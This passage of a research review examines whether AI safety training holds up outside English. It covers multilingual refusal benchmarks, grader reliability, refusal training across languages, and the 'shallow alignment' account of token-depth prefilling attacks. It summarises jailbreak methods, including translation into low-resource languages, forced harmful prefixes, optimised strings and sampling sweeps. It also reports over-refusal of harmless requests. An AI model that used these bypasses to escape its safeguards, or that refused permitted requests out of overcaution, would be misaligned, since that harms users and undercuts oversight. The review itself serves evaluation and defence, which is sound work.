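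A drop in safety could show up in any of the three language terms, so the researchers anchored the scale with 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in every language, holding their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps are small. In simulations designed to resemble their data, 2.5% to 27% of the anchors had real gaps. In the worst case they simulated, half of all requests became harder, and the method picked more affected requests as anchors than random choice would have.

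This limits what we can learn about safety training from the formula. If refusals transfer badly on most requests, the anchors are affected too, and the formula attributes much of the drop in refusals to the language. Zhang and colleagues call γ the "global language processing difficulty", but the data only show whether each response was safe. A high γ could therefore mean that models understand the language poorly or that they understand it well and refuse less.

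The estimates suggest that GPT and Claude models were mostly less robust outside English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were mostly more robust. In Javanese, 44% of requests had a gap larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for requests about theft or weapons than for those about discrimination. Much also carried over between languages. When fitted without any data from one language, the formula still assigned a safe response in that language a higher probability than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time.

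Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. A few of these errors did produce very large gaps. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm a car, and "drugs" became "medicine". GPT-5.2 still graded 57% of the responses to the Bengali car question as unsafe. Versions of that question in different languages account for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Some accurate translations also had large gaps, possibly because they mentioned things foreign to the target culture, such as US Social Security numbers.

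MultiJail also contains requests that aren't clearly harmful. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as mostly harmless or open to a harmless reading. A model that refuses these requests is counted as safe, although it is only being overcautious.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the harmful requests that a model answered safely in English, the share that got an unsafe answer after translation, averaged over languages, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% depending on the model.

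These figures look much worse than those for MultiJail, partly because the measure also picks up random variation in a model's answers. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers at random to 30% of harmful requests in every language. Of the requests it answered safely in English, 30% would still get an unsafe answer in Swahili, so the measure would be 30% even though language had no effect. Real models are less random than that, but Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 18–28% of prompts switch between refusal and compliance when only the random seed or the sampling settings change. Counting the requests that were safe in translation but unsafe in English is one way to see how much of the measured effect is chance.

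An earlier account, Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), supports this reading. It describes an evaluation of ten models in the same number of languages, apparently with the same data. In most models, the unsafe-response rate was 6 to 25 points higher in the low-resource languages than in English. The others had high rates in every language, with a rise of less than 6 points. One of these models could still score badly on Migone's measure. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in large gaps, and its announcement for a technology conference (Welo Data, 2026) names Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation.

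Human translators produced MultiJail in ten languages, whereas Welo Data used commercial machine translation and had people check only samples, so translation quality is a bigger worry here. The odds of an unsafe response were 60–90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. But Migone warns that this ordering is hard to separate from the effect of degenerate translations, such as garbled or repetitive text. The families where models seem least safe may be those where the translation software works worst. However, models differed in which families they handled badly, and those differences remained after every control Migone applied.

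The ranking of the models was also unstable. Migone calculated the same quantity using three ways of choosing the starting English answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their responses stayed the same. This makes the study poor evidence about which model is safest, though it is still decent evidence that translation often turns a safe answer into an unsafe one.

### Larger and newer models

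When humans graded the responses, the gap between English and other languages was modest in two larger open models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that Singapore's AI safety institute led with partners from seven other countries and the EU. The testers gave Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B (now two generations old) up to 699 requests in each of ten languages. Annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both relevant and safe. On average, they found 85.1% of responses acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10–15% of English.

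Mandarin and Japanese, like Swahili, trailed English, so the lag also affected languages with plenty of text. On requests about private information, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. Between Cantonese and English, responses acceptable only in English were about as common as responses acceptable only in Cantonese. The institutes used a single run per language, so small differences may be noise.

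*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with 670 prompts in each of four languages, includes newer commercial models. It scores safety from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and across all four languages. Among the other 12 models, the multilingual score was on average 0.03 lower than the English score. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the multilingual set than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and Llama 3 8B from 0.61 to 0.53.

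Those figures slightly understate the gap because the multilingual average includes English. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an average of 0.53 implies a score of about 0.49 in the other three languages. Two strong models scored perfectly in all four languages, so the test can't reveal weaknesses that harder requests or less common languages might expose.

### One small model, opposite results

Several of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, with conflicting results on whether it is safer in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave it 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined. Anyanwu and colleagues, however, found it safer in Yoruba than in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which also used HarmBench and tested leading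 open models in up to 59 languages, reports that its Llama model failed most often in English.

The Yoruba results in the first two studies are close. Llama gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests in one, and its rate in each non-English language was between 6.7% and 10.7% in the other. The English rates were much further apart, at roughly 34% and zero. Whether Llama looked safer in English or in Yoruba apparently depended more on which English requests the researchers chose, and on who graded the answers, than on how it answered in Yoruba. The zero also comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be a few per cent.

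Other open models followed the usual pattern and were less safe in translation. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that Olmo, a fully open model, responded unsafely to 0% of HarmBench requests in English and 13.7% in translation. On the study's other set of requests, Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translations as on the English originals.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) also measured refusals of harmless requests, using XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, refused unsafe requests at much the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the 11 other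 languages. Qwen is therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages, and it errs on the side of refusing. The results on unsafe requests alone would suggest that its safety training carries over well.

### Why refusals and exam scores are hard to compare

Exam answers can be checked against a key, but a grader has to judge whether a response is safe, and graders are more reliable in some languages than in others. In the joint test, the institutes' human annotators and an AI grader disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gap with English that the test was meant to measure. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. Vij and colleagues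 also observed that responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so counting explicit refusals would make these languages look less safe.

The choice of grader can change a result even when the responses stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the unsafe-response rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration went from 6.6% to 9.7%. Agreement between their three AI graders was lowest in Javanese. Grading errors matter more for safety than for exams because unsafe responses are usually rare. If a grader wrongly marks one safe response in 20 as unsafe, a true rate of 5% is measured as nearly 10%, while the same error rate would barely change an exam score of 80%.

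Commercial services may also run classifiers, which are separate filters that block some requests and responses. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, notes that safety can degrade outside English. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the model, the filters or both are responsible, and recommends testing them separately. Most evaluators can't, because they reach commercial models only through the developer's service. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests commercial models through their developers' services and open models without any filters. When a commercial model outscores an open one on such an index, part of the difference may come from the filters.

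Filters also have language gaps. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one open filter, PolyGuard, covers 17 languages and another, Qwen3Guard, covers 119, and their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation from English. A filter could hide a model's weakness in French and do nothing about the same weakness in Yoruba. The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may therefore reflect filtering by the services as much as the models' safety training. In the Grok results, though, under 1% of requests were blocked in each of the four languages that Zhang and colleagues audited, too few to explain the reversal.

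A response can also be both unsafe and useless. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant replies to almost all requests in high-resource languages, but to only 80% in low-resource ones. In the joint test, a question in Telugu about someone's parents produced a muddled story about a film star. Graders have no obvious way to score a garbled attempt to help with a crime. Weak language skills will look like weak safety training if they count it as unsafe, or like good safety training if they count it as safe.

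For chemical, biological and cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring whether a response helps a user do more than they could without the model. This comes closer to measuring the harm people fear, but it requires subject experts who are also fluent in the language. The result also depends heavily on capability, so a model that refused nothing in Yoruba would look fairly safe if its Yoruba were too poor to explain anything dangerous. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* similarly left out HarmBench's copyright requests because those requests measured capability instead of safety.

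Even with perfect grading, the comparison would depend on whether successes or failures are counted. GPT-4.1's exam score of 72% in Swahili is 90% of its English score, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate of 80.6% in Bengali is 83% of its English rate, so capability and safety seem to carry over about equally well. But GPT-4.1's error rate was 1.4 times as high in Swahili as in English (28% against 20%), while Llama's rate of failing to refuse was almost eight times as high in Bengali (19.4% against 2.5%). Safety looks far more fragile when failures are counted, and the data give no reason to prefer either measure. An item response model could be fitted to exam answers as well, but its units depend on the questions and models in the test, so half a unit on an exam need not equal half a unit on a set of harmful requests.

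### Studies that measure both on one model

A few studies measure capability and safety in the same model. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 mathematics problems as well as its safety requests, in English and the same 11 languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) measured both the unsafe-response rate and Global-MMLU scores in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But it started from versions modified to remove their refusals, so its results show more about the effects of new safety training than about how far Meta's own training carried across languages. *The Language Barrier* measured harmfulness and relevance together in GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

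None of these models is a current frontier model. For the strongest commercial models, the evidence comes from separate tests of different models. Claude Fable 5.2 does nearly as well on exam questions in Yoruba as in English, and Claude Opus 4.8 shows no safety gap across the four languages of *AIR-BENCH Live*. Neither result suggests that safety lags behind capability, but they can't be combined to compare the two.

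Capability scores and refusal rates are on different scales even when they come from the same model, but we can still compare how the languages rank on each. If poor comprehension explained the missing refusals, a model should refuse least in the languages it understands least. Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer unsafe requests in Turkish than in Bengali, although far more Turkish text is available online. Poor comprehension doesn't easily explain this, and the model's mathematics results in the two languages would help check whether it understands Turkish better.

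A stronger test would hold comprehension fixed. Researchers could ask a model to translate or summarise each request, keep only those it had evidently understood in both languages, and then compare its refusals of harmful and harmless requests between the languages. Any remaining gap would be hard to attribute to language skill, whatever scale the exams used. Anyanwu and colleagues came close to this design by recording comprehension alongside refusal, so their GPT-4o mini result is stronger evidence of a real safety gap than many larger differences in studies that did not check comprehension.

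## Unequal data as an explanation

A language can be short of ordinary text for pretraining, of example refusals for fine-tuning, or of people and reward models able to judge answers in it. Languages short of one of these are usually short of the others, so a correlation between safety and the amount of data can't show which shortage makes models less safe. The difference matters because a developer can produce a few thousand Yoruba refusals fairly cheaply, but ordinary Yoruba text on the scale of English doesn't exist. Without good judges, a developer also can't easily tell whether safety training in Yoruba has worked.

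### What developers disclose

Most published figures for pretraining data give only the share of English, or of all other languages combined. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites an English share of 92.65% for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which is slightly above Llama 2's share. Like Meta's figures for Llama 2 and Llama 3, this doesn't show how much of the training data was in Yoruba or Latvian.

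*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes the fine-tuning of Aya 101 in unusual detail. The base model was mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 101 languages, and it was fine-tuned on 203 million examples in the same languages. English made up 21.5% of the examples, compared with 39% in an earlier multilingual collection. Nearly all the examples came from templates and machine translation. Fluent speakers wrote or corrected about 200,000 of them, roughly 0.1% of the total, in a year-long project with 2,997 participants from 110 countries.

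Developers disclose less about safety examples. *The Language Barrier* notes that Meta did not reveal the languages or sources of the safety data for Llama 2's chat version. Yong and colleagues point out that, for Llama 3, Meta published adversarial testing results for only eight languages, six of them high-resource. Outsiders therefore usually can't work out how many refusals in Thai or Yoruba a commercial model was trained on.

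Published research also concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues counted safety papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops of 2024 and found 118 on English alone and 35 on other languages or on several languages. Those 35 were about 23% of the total, a similar share to 2023. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies and classed 189 as English-only or dominated by English, although their database searches required a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". These counts cover published research, so they are only indirect evidence of what companies put into their training data.

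### Equal safety data in an English-heavy model

If a shortage of refusals causes the gap, giving every language the same number should close it. *The Language Barrier* tested this in 2024 on Llama 2 7B. The researchers machine-translated Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of human preference data, into several languages and trained on all the versions together. They then tested the model in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu). The harmful shares below leave out irrelevant replies:

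| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful share, high-resource | Harmful share, low-resource | Relevant replies, high-resource | Relevant replies, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

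The gap between the two groups grew from 3 points to 13 after fine-tuning on balanced data. Training on a single low-resource language did not help either, even in low-resource languages. The researchers concluded that pretraining was the cause, because a model pretrained on very little Hausa can't learn much from Hausa refusals.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly because of those irrelevant replies. After the balanced fine-tuning, only 28% of replies in the low-resource languages were relevant, and 71% of those were harmful. So about 20% of all requests in these languages got a relevant and harmful reply, compared with about 22% in the high-resource languages. For Meta's chat version, the same calculation gives 21% in the low-resource languages and 32% in the high-resource ones. The low-resource languages were therefore no less safe if every request counts. Leaving out irrelevant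 replies is defensible because it roughly limits the comparison to requests the model understood, but the remaining requests may then differ between the two groups.

The researchers also tested the effect of more pretraining text by repeating the balanced fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual translation data. The harmful share fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If unequal pretraining data explained the gap, the extra text should have narrowed it.

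Translation errors are another possible cause. One fairly small translation model produced the training data, translated the test requests and turned the replies back into English for grading. If it translated poorly into Kamba, the fine-tuned model was trained on poor Kamba refusals, however many there were. The experiment still shows that equal numbers of translated refusals may not be enough for a model that can barely use the language.

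### Where the 78–89% reduction came from

Lucas and colleagues accept that the problem originates in pretraining and call safety training after pretraining "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages. They recommend putting safety material into pretraining instead, and credit this approach with reducing harm by 78–89%, but that figure comes from Üstün and colleagues, who added refusals during fine-tuning.

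Üstün and colleagues used a method called safety context distillation. They gave an early version of Aya harmful requests with an instruction to respond safely, and collected its refusals. They then trained the final model on the same requests and refusals, leaving out the instruction, so that it would refuse without being told to. They used 1,360 requests per language, with machine translations where no version existed in that language, and gave the refusals a weight of 3% in the fine-tuning mix.

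Before this step, human judges rated 89–90% of Aya's replies to harmful requests as harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi. Afterwards, they rated 4–11% as harmful, with Hindi the highest. The researchers classify all three languages as higher-resourced, so the 78–89% reduction covers no low-resource languages. A table by Lucas and colleagues nevertheless gives 78% as the reduction in low-resource languages. That figure seems to be the Hindi result.

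For lower-resourced languages the only evidence is GPT-4's ratings, which agreed with the human judges 93% of the time in the three languages that both rated. By those ratings, the unsafe-response rate in Scottish Gaelic fell from 71% to about 10%. This large improvement from fine-tuning alone counts against the claim that safety training after pretraining can't work. But it doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant, because mT5 had already been pretrained on text in all 101 languages, and Aya's fine-tuning included a great deal of ordinary material in them. Perhaps training on refusals in a language works once a model can handle that language reasonably well, which would reconcile this result with Llama 2's failure in Hausa.

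The test was also easy, because the held-out requests came from one of the collections that supplied the training requests. The safety training lowered Aya's scores on general tests by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The researchers suspect that the refusals caused the drop because they were repetitive and narrow in subject.

Lucas and colleagues tested classifiers that detect harmful text on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, accuracy averaged 82.8% on standard American English and 67.1% on the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples reduced this gap to 0.2 points or less, though for six dialects the classifiers still missed harmful text more often, by about 6 points. The researchers treat that remainder as proof that fine-tuning can't make up for pretraining, but fine-tuning nearly closed the accuracy gap, which suggests that most of it came from a shortage of labelled examples.

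### English refusals against refusals in twelve languages

A more controlled comparison uses RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* applied DPO to the two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals had been removed, and varied only the training data. The table gives the average unsafe-response rates:

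| Languages in training | Examples | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Eleven, without English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

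The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text available than Hausa or Yoruba. Polish would count as high-resource by its share of Common Crawl.

In the larger model, training on English refusals alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language but left rates of 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on refusals in all twelve languages cut these to 0.7% and 1.5%. Some of the improvement could come from having more data, because the twelve-language set is 12 times the size of the English one. However, adding other high-resource languages, which increased the number of examples sixfold, lowered the average harmful-answer rate for the lower-resource group only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the six lower-resource languages doubled the number of examples again and lowered the average to 0.8%. This supports the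 view that it matters whether the training includes refusals in the language itself.

The smaller model's results contradict this, because it was safer in the lower-resource languages after training on English alone than after training on all 12 languages. The researchers also trained it on one language at a time, with 2,889 examples each. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, training on English refusals made the model safer than training on refusals in the language itself. After training in Latvian, for example, the model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of Latvian requests, compared with 6.2% after training in English. The model trained in Latvian also still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests.

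With the same number of examples, the model learned more from refusals in English than from refusals in Latvian. This is consistent with a shortage of pretraining text in Latvian, if models learn best from examples in languages they know well. Small differences may be noise, though, since each language had only one training run. English-only training also made the 8B model less likely to answer in the language of the request. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept answering in the right language.

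Both models had already been through Meta's safety training. Traces of that training may have remained after their refusals were removed, and a model might relearn refusals more easily than it learns them for the first time. English-only training might therefore transfer less well in a model that had never had safety training.

Training on all twelve languages hardly reduced the 70B model's general ability. Its average Global-MMLU score fell by 0.2 points in the high-resource languages and 0.3 in the lower-resource ones. But in short writing tasks, an AI grader judged most versions of the 70B model less correct than before, especially in lower-resource languages. The training also risked making the model refuse harmless requests, because the preferred answer in every training example was a refusal, and a low unsafe-response rate does not rule this out.

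### Who can judge the answers?

According to Lucas and colleagues, reward models are 49–50% accurate in low-resource languages, no better than chance at telling a good answer from a bad one. The figure comes from *The Language Barrier*, where one reward model, trained on the translated comparisons, scored 63.3% in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Extra training intended to make it more consistent raised the low-resource score to 49.9%. Lucas and colleagues write that accuracy stays at chance "regardless of model scale", but an experiment at a single scale can't show that. They acknowledge elsewhere that the figure rests mainly on this source and needs replication.

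The reward model's failure in low-resource languages apparently did not cause the safety gap in this experiment, because the gap existed before the reward model was used. Such a failure could in principle cause a gap, since a reward model that does no better than chance gives reinforcement learning no useful signal. Here, though, the reward model performed poorly in all the languages. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's harmful share by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages, where the reward model did better than chance, and by 7.4 points in the low-resource ones, where it did not.

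Better reward models transfer well between major languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained some 3-billion-parameter reward models on 86,000 English comparisons, and others on machine translations of those comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. On safety questions in those four languages, the English-trained models chose the better answer 82.6–89.3% of the time. They beat the models trained in the target language in all eight cases, by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

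Translation errors in the training data may have held back the target-language models. Hong and colleagues suggest another reason, that training in English disturbs the base model's representations of different languages least. Either way, a developer who lacks Korean comparisons may get better results from English ones than from Korean translations of them.

Accuracy still drops outside English. Hong and colleagues also tested four existing judges, including GPT-4o, on questions about chat, safety and reasoning. They scored 86–91% in English but 70–74% in Chinese. The Chinese questions were translations, so some of the drop may come from the test itself. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found that a reward model trained in one language could guide training in another, and that people sometimes preferred the results to those from a reward model in the target language. That test covered summaries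 and open-ended conversation, not refusals. Neither experiment is evidence about a language like Hausa.

Human judges are scarce too. Üstün and colleagues had professional annotators for only three of the 11 languages in their safety test, and nobody checked GPT-4's ratings in Zulu. Judging quality can also make up for a shortage of examples. In a Hindi experiment described in a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 translated preference examples selected with a quality filter did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, but such a filter requires something that can recognise good Hindi.

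### Preference tuning that carries over from English

Some safety training transfers without any data in the target language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same text. They gave the models toxic opening lines in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it fell from 49–64% to 14–23%. The smaller effect may be because the researchers adjusted fewer than 2% of the trainable parameters in those four models.

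Even this result is consistent with a shortage of pretraining text. Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least pretraining text. Li and colleagues also found that toxicity fell more in languages where the model's activations more reliably matched a sentence to its English translation (correlation 0.73). But the best results came from Romance and Germanic languages, which resemble English in vocabulary, script and word order, so similarity to English could account for some of the pattern.

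Preference tuning for general quality also transfers across languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) trained Aya 23 8B on comparisons of ordinary answers and measured how often its answers beat a competing model's in languages left out of the training. The win rate was 46.3% after training in English alone and 54.9% after training in five languages. The choice of training algorithm had a similar effect. A method that learns from answers the model generates during training raised the win rate in unseen languages by up to 8.3 points compared with DPO.

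Yong and colleagues ask why training against toxic text transfers to other languages when refusal training does not. One possible reason is that a model can write less toxic text by making certain words less likely, whereas to refuse, it has to recognise what a request is for and switch to a different kind of reply. But the contrast is smaller than their question implies. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, training on English refusals reduced harmful answers from the 70B model by 87% in the lower-resource European languages. That is a larger proportional drop than English training against toxic text produced in any of the 7–8B models, although the two measures aren't equivalent.

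The choice of languages probably explains more. Li and colleagues could test only languages covered by their toxicity detector, all of them high- or medium-resource, and Hong and colleagues tested four major languages. Safety training most clearly failed to carry over in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu, with a model that had been trained on very little text in any of them. Nobody in these studies tested the toxicity training in Hausa or Igbo.

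The measures also differ. A reward model succeeds if it ranks the better of two given answers first, and a win rate rises if answers improve a little on average. The unsafe-response rate improves only when the model stops giving harmful answers, so modest transfer could look like success on the first two measures and failure on this one.

### How much of the gap data can explain

Harmful replies can correlate strongly with how little data a language has. *The Language Barrier* found that 0–2% of GPT-4's relevant replies to harmful requests were harmful in each of nine high-resource languages, compared with 25–38% in each of nine low-resource ones. But low-resource languages also tend to have worse test translations, longer token sequences and less in common with English, and a correlation can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of data volume.

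Meta did not list any of the six lower-resource languages in the RefusEU test among those for which it prepared fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that the original model, before anyone removed its refusals, had an unsafe-response rate of only 2.3% in Polish, about as low as in Italian and Spanish, for which Meta did prepare data. The rates were 12–15% in Czech, Slovak and Lithuanian, and about 34% in Slovenian and Latvian. If the shortage of fine-tuning data were decisive, the rates should be about equally high in all six. Polish has the most text online of the six, so the results favour the pretraining version of the explanation, though one language is weak evidence.

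Data volume can't be the whole cause even within this family. The gap between the average rates in the high-resource and lower-resource groups was 16 points in the 8B model but only 3 points in the 70B model. Meta presumably trained both on much the same mix of languages, so the larger model made better use of the same unequal data.

Experiments that add data give the most direct evidence, and they suggest that shortages of pretraining text and refusal examples interact. Adding refusals in the target language greatly reduced harmful answers in Aya, which had broad language coverage, and in the 70B Llama model, but did little for Llama 2 in languages it barely knew. Only the ALMA experiment added pretraining text, and it left the gap unchanged. None of these experiments varied pretraining text and refusals independently. Doing so for Yoruba, for example, would require at least four copies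 of one model: one trained on extra Yoruba text, one on Yoruba refusals, one on both and one on neither. Researchers would also need to check how well each copy understood the test requests.

GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests in Yoruba but refused almost none, so a shortage of Yoruba pretraining text does not easily explain its behaviour. A shortage of Yoruba refusal examples in its safety fine-tuning data would explain it better, but confirming this would require checking OpenAI's training data.

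The 22 configurations that were least safe in English are a more serious problem for this explanation. English has the most pretraining text, almost certainly the most safety examples and the best judges, so it should be the safest language under any version of the explanation. Poor comprehension of other languages can reverse the ranking, as it apparently did for Aya in Zulu before safety training, but the audit of Grok found too few comprehension failures to explain Grok's reversal.

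A defender of the data explanation could point out that helpfulness examples are also mostly in English, at least in the models whose developers have published figures. Training a model to be helpful in English might also make it more willing to help with harmful requests in English. This is plausible but untested. If it is true, the safety gap depends on the balance between safety training and helpfulness training, and the amount of data in a language no longer predicts whether a model is safer in that language than in English.

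## Shallow fine-tuning as an explanation

The shallow fine-tuning explanation holds that safety training, even on many examples of refusals, mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers, whereas capabilities draw on everything the model learned in pretraining. Refusals learned this way might not carry over to other languages.

### From the superficial alignment hypothesis to safety

The explanation grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, a claim about fine-tuning in general that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only teaches it which of its existing formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, so they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, with no preference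 tuning. Crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed the model fully or partly declining a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malice was implicit. It had apparently learned to refuse blatant requests better than disguised ones. Thirteen examples is very few, though, so this result doesn't show that the much larger sets developers use have equally shallow effects.

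The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and that supporters rely on three different kinds of evidence: a model can adapt after training on a few examples, after changes to a few parameters, or with only a well-chosen prompt. A change can be small in one of these ways and large in another. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in some models but does not establish that fine-tuning affects only style.

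### Depth measured in tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made a narrower, measurable claim in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Depth here means position in the answer, not layer in the model.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its unsafe-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to give instructions. Safety training can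 therefore get most of its effect just by making such an opening likely.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared each tuned model with its base model using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At position *k* of an answer it is:

D_k = Σ_v P_tuned(v) · ln[ P_tuned(v) / P_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and both models see the same request and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. A value of zero means they predict the next token identically. In an invented example with only two possible openings, the base model gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, while the tuned model gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 1.34. If the base model gives two options for a later word 60% and 40%, and the tuned model gives them 62% and 38%, the divergence there is less than 0.001.

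Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 requests, then ran the models over those answers token by token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Low divergence later in an answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because a half-finished set of instructions leaves little doubt about the next word and any two competent models would largely agree on it. The tuned model's behaviour is stronger evidence. When forced to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 went on to give unsafe answers 42% of the time.

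One proposed explanation is that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model rarely produces a harmful continuation for training to penalise.

So they wrote training examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the chat model further on 256 harmful requests, and half the time they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows how often four kinds of attack then produced harmful answers:

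| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before deeper training | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forcing 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a specially optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

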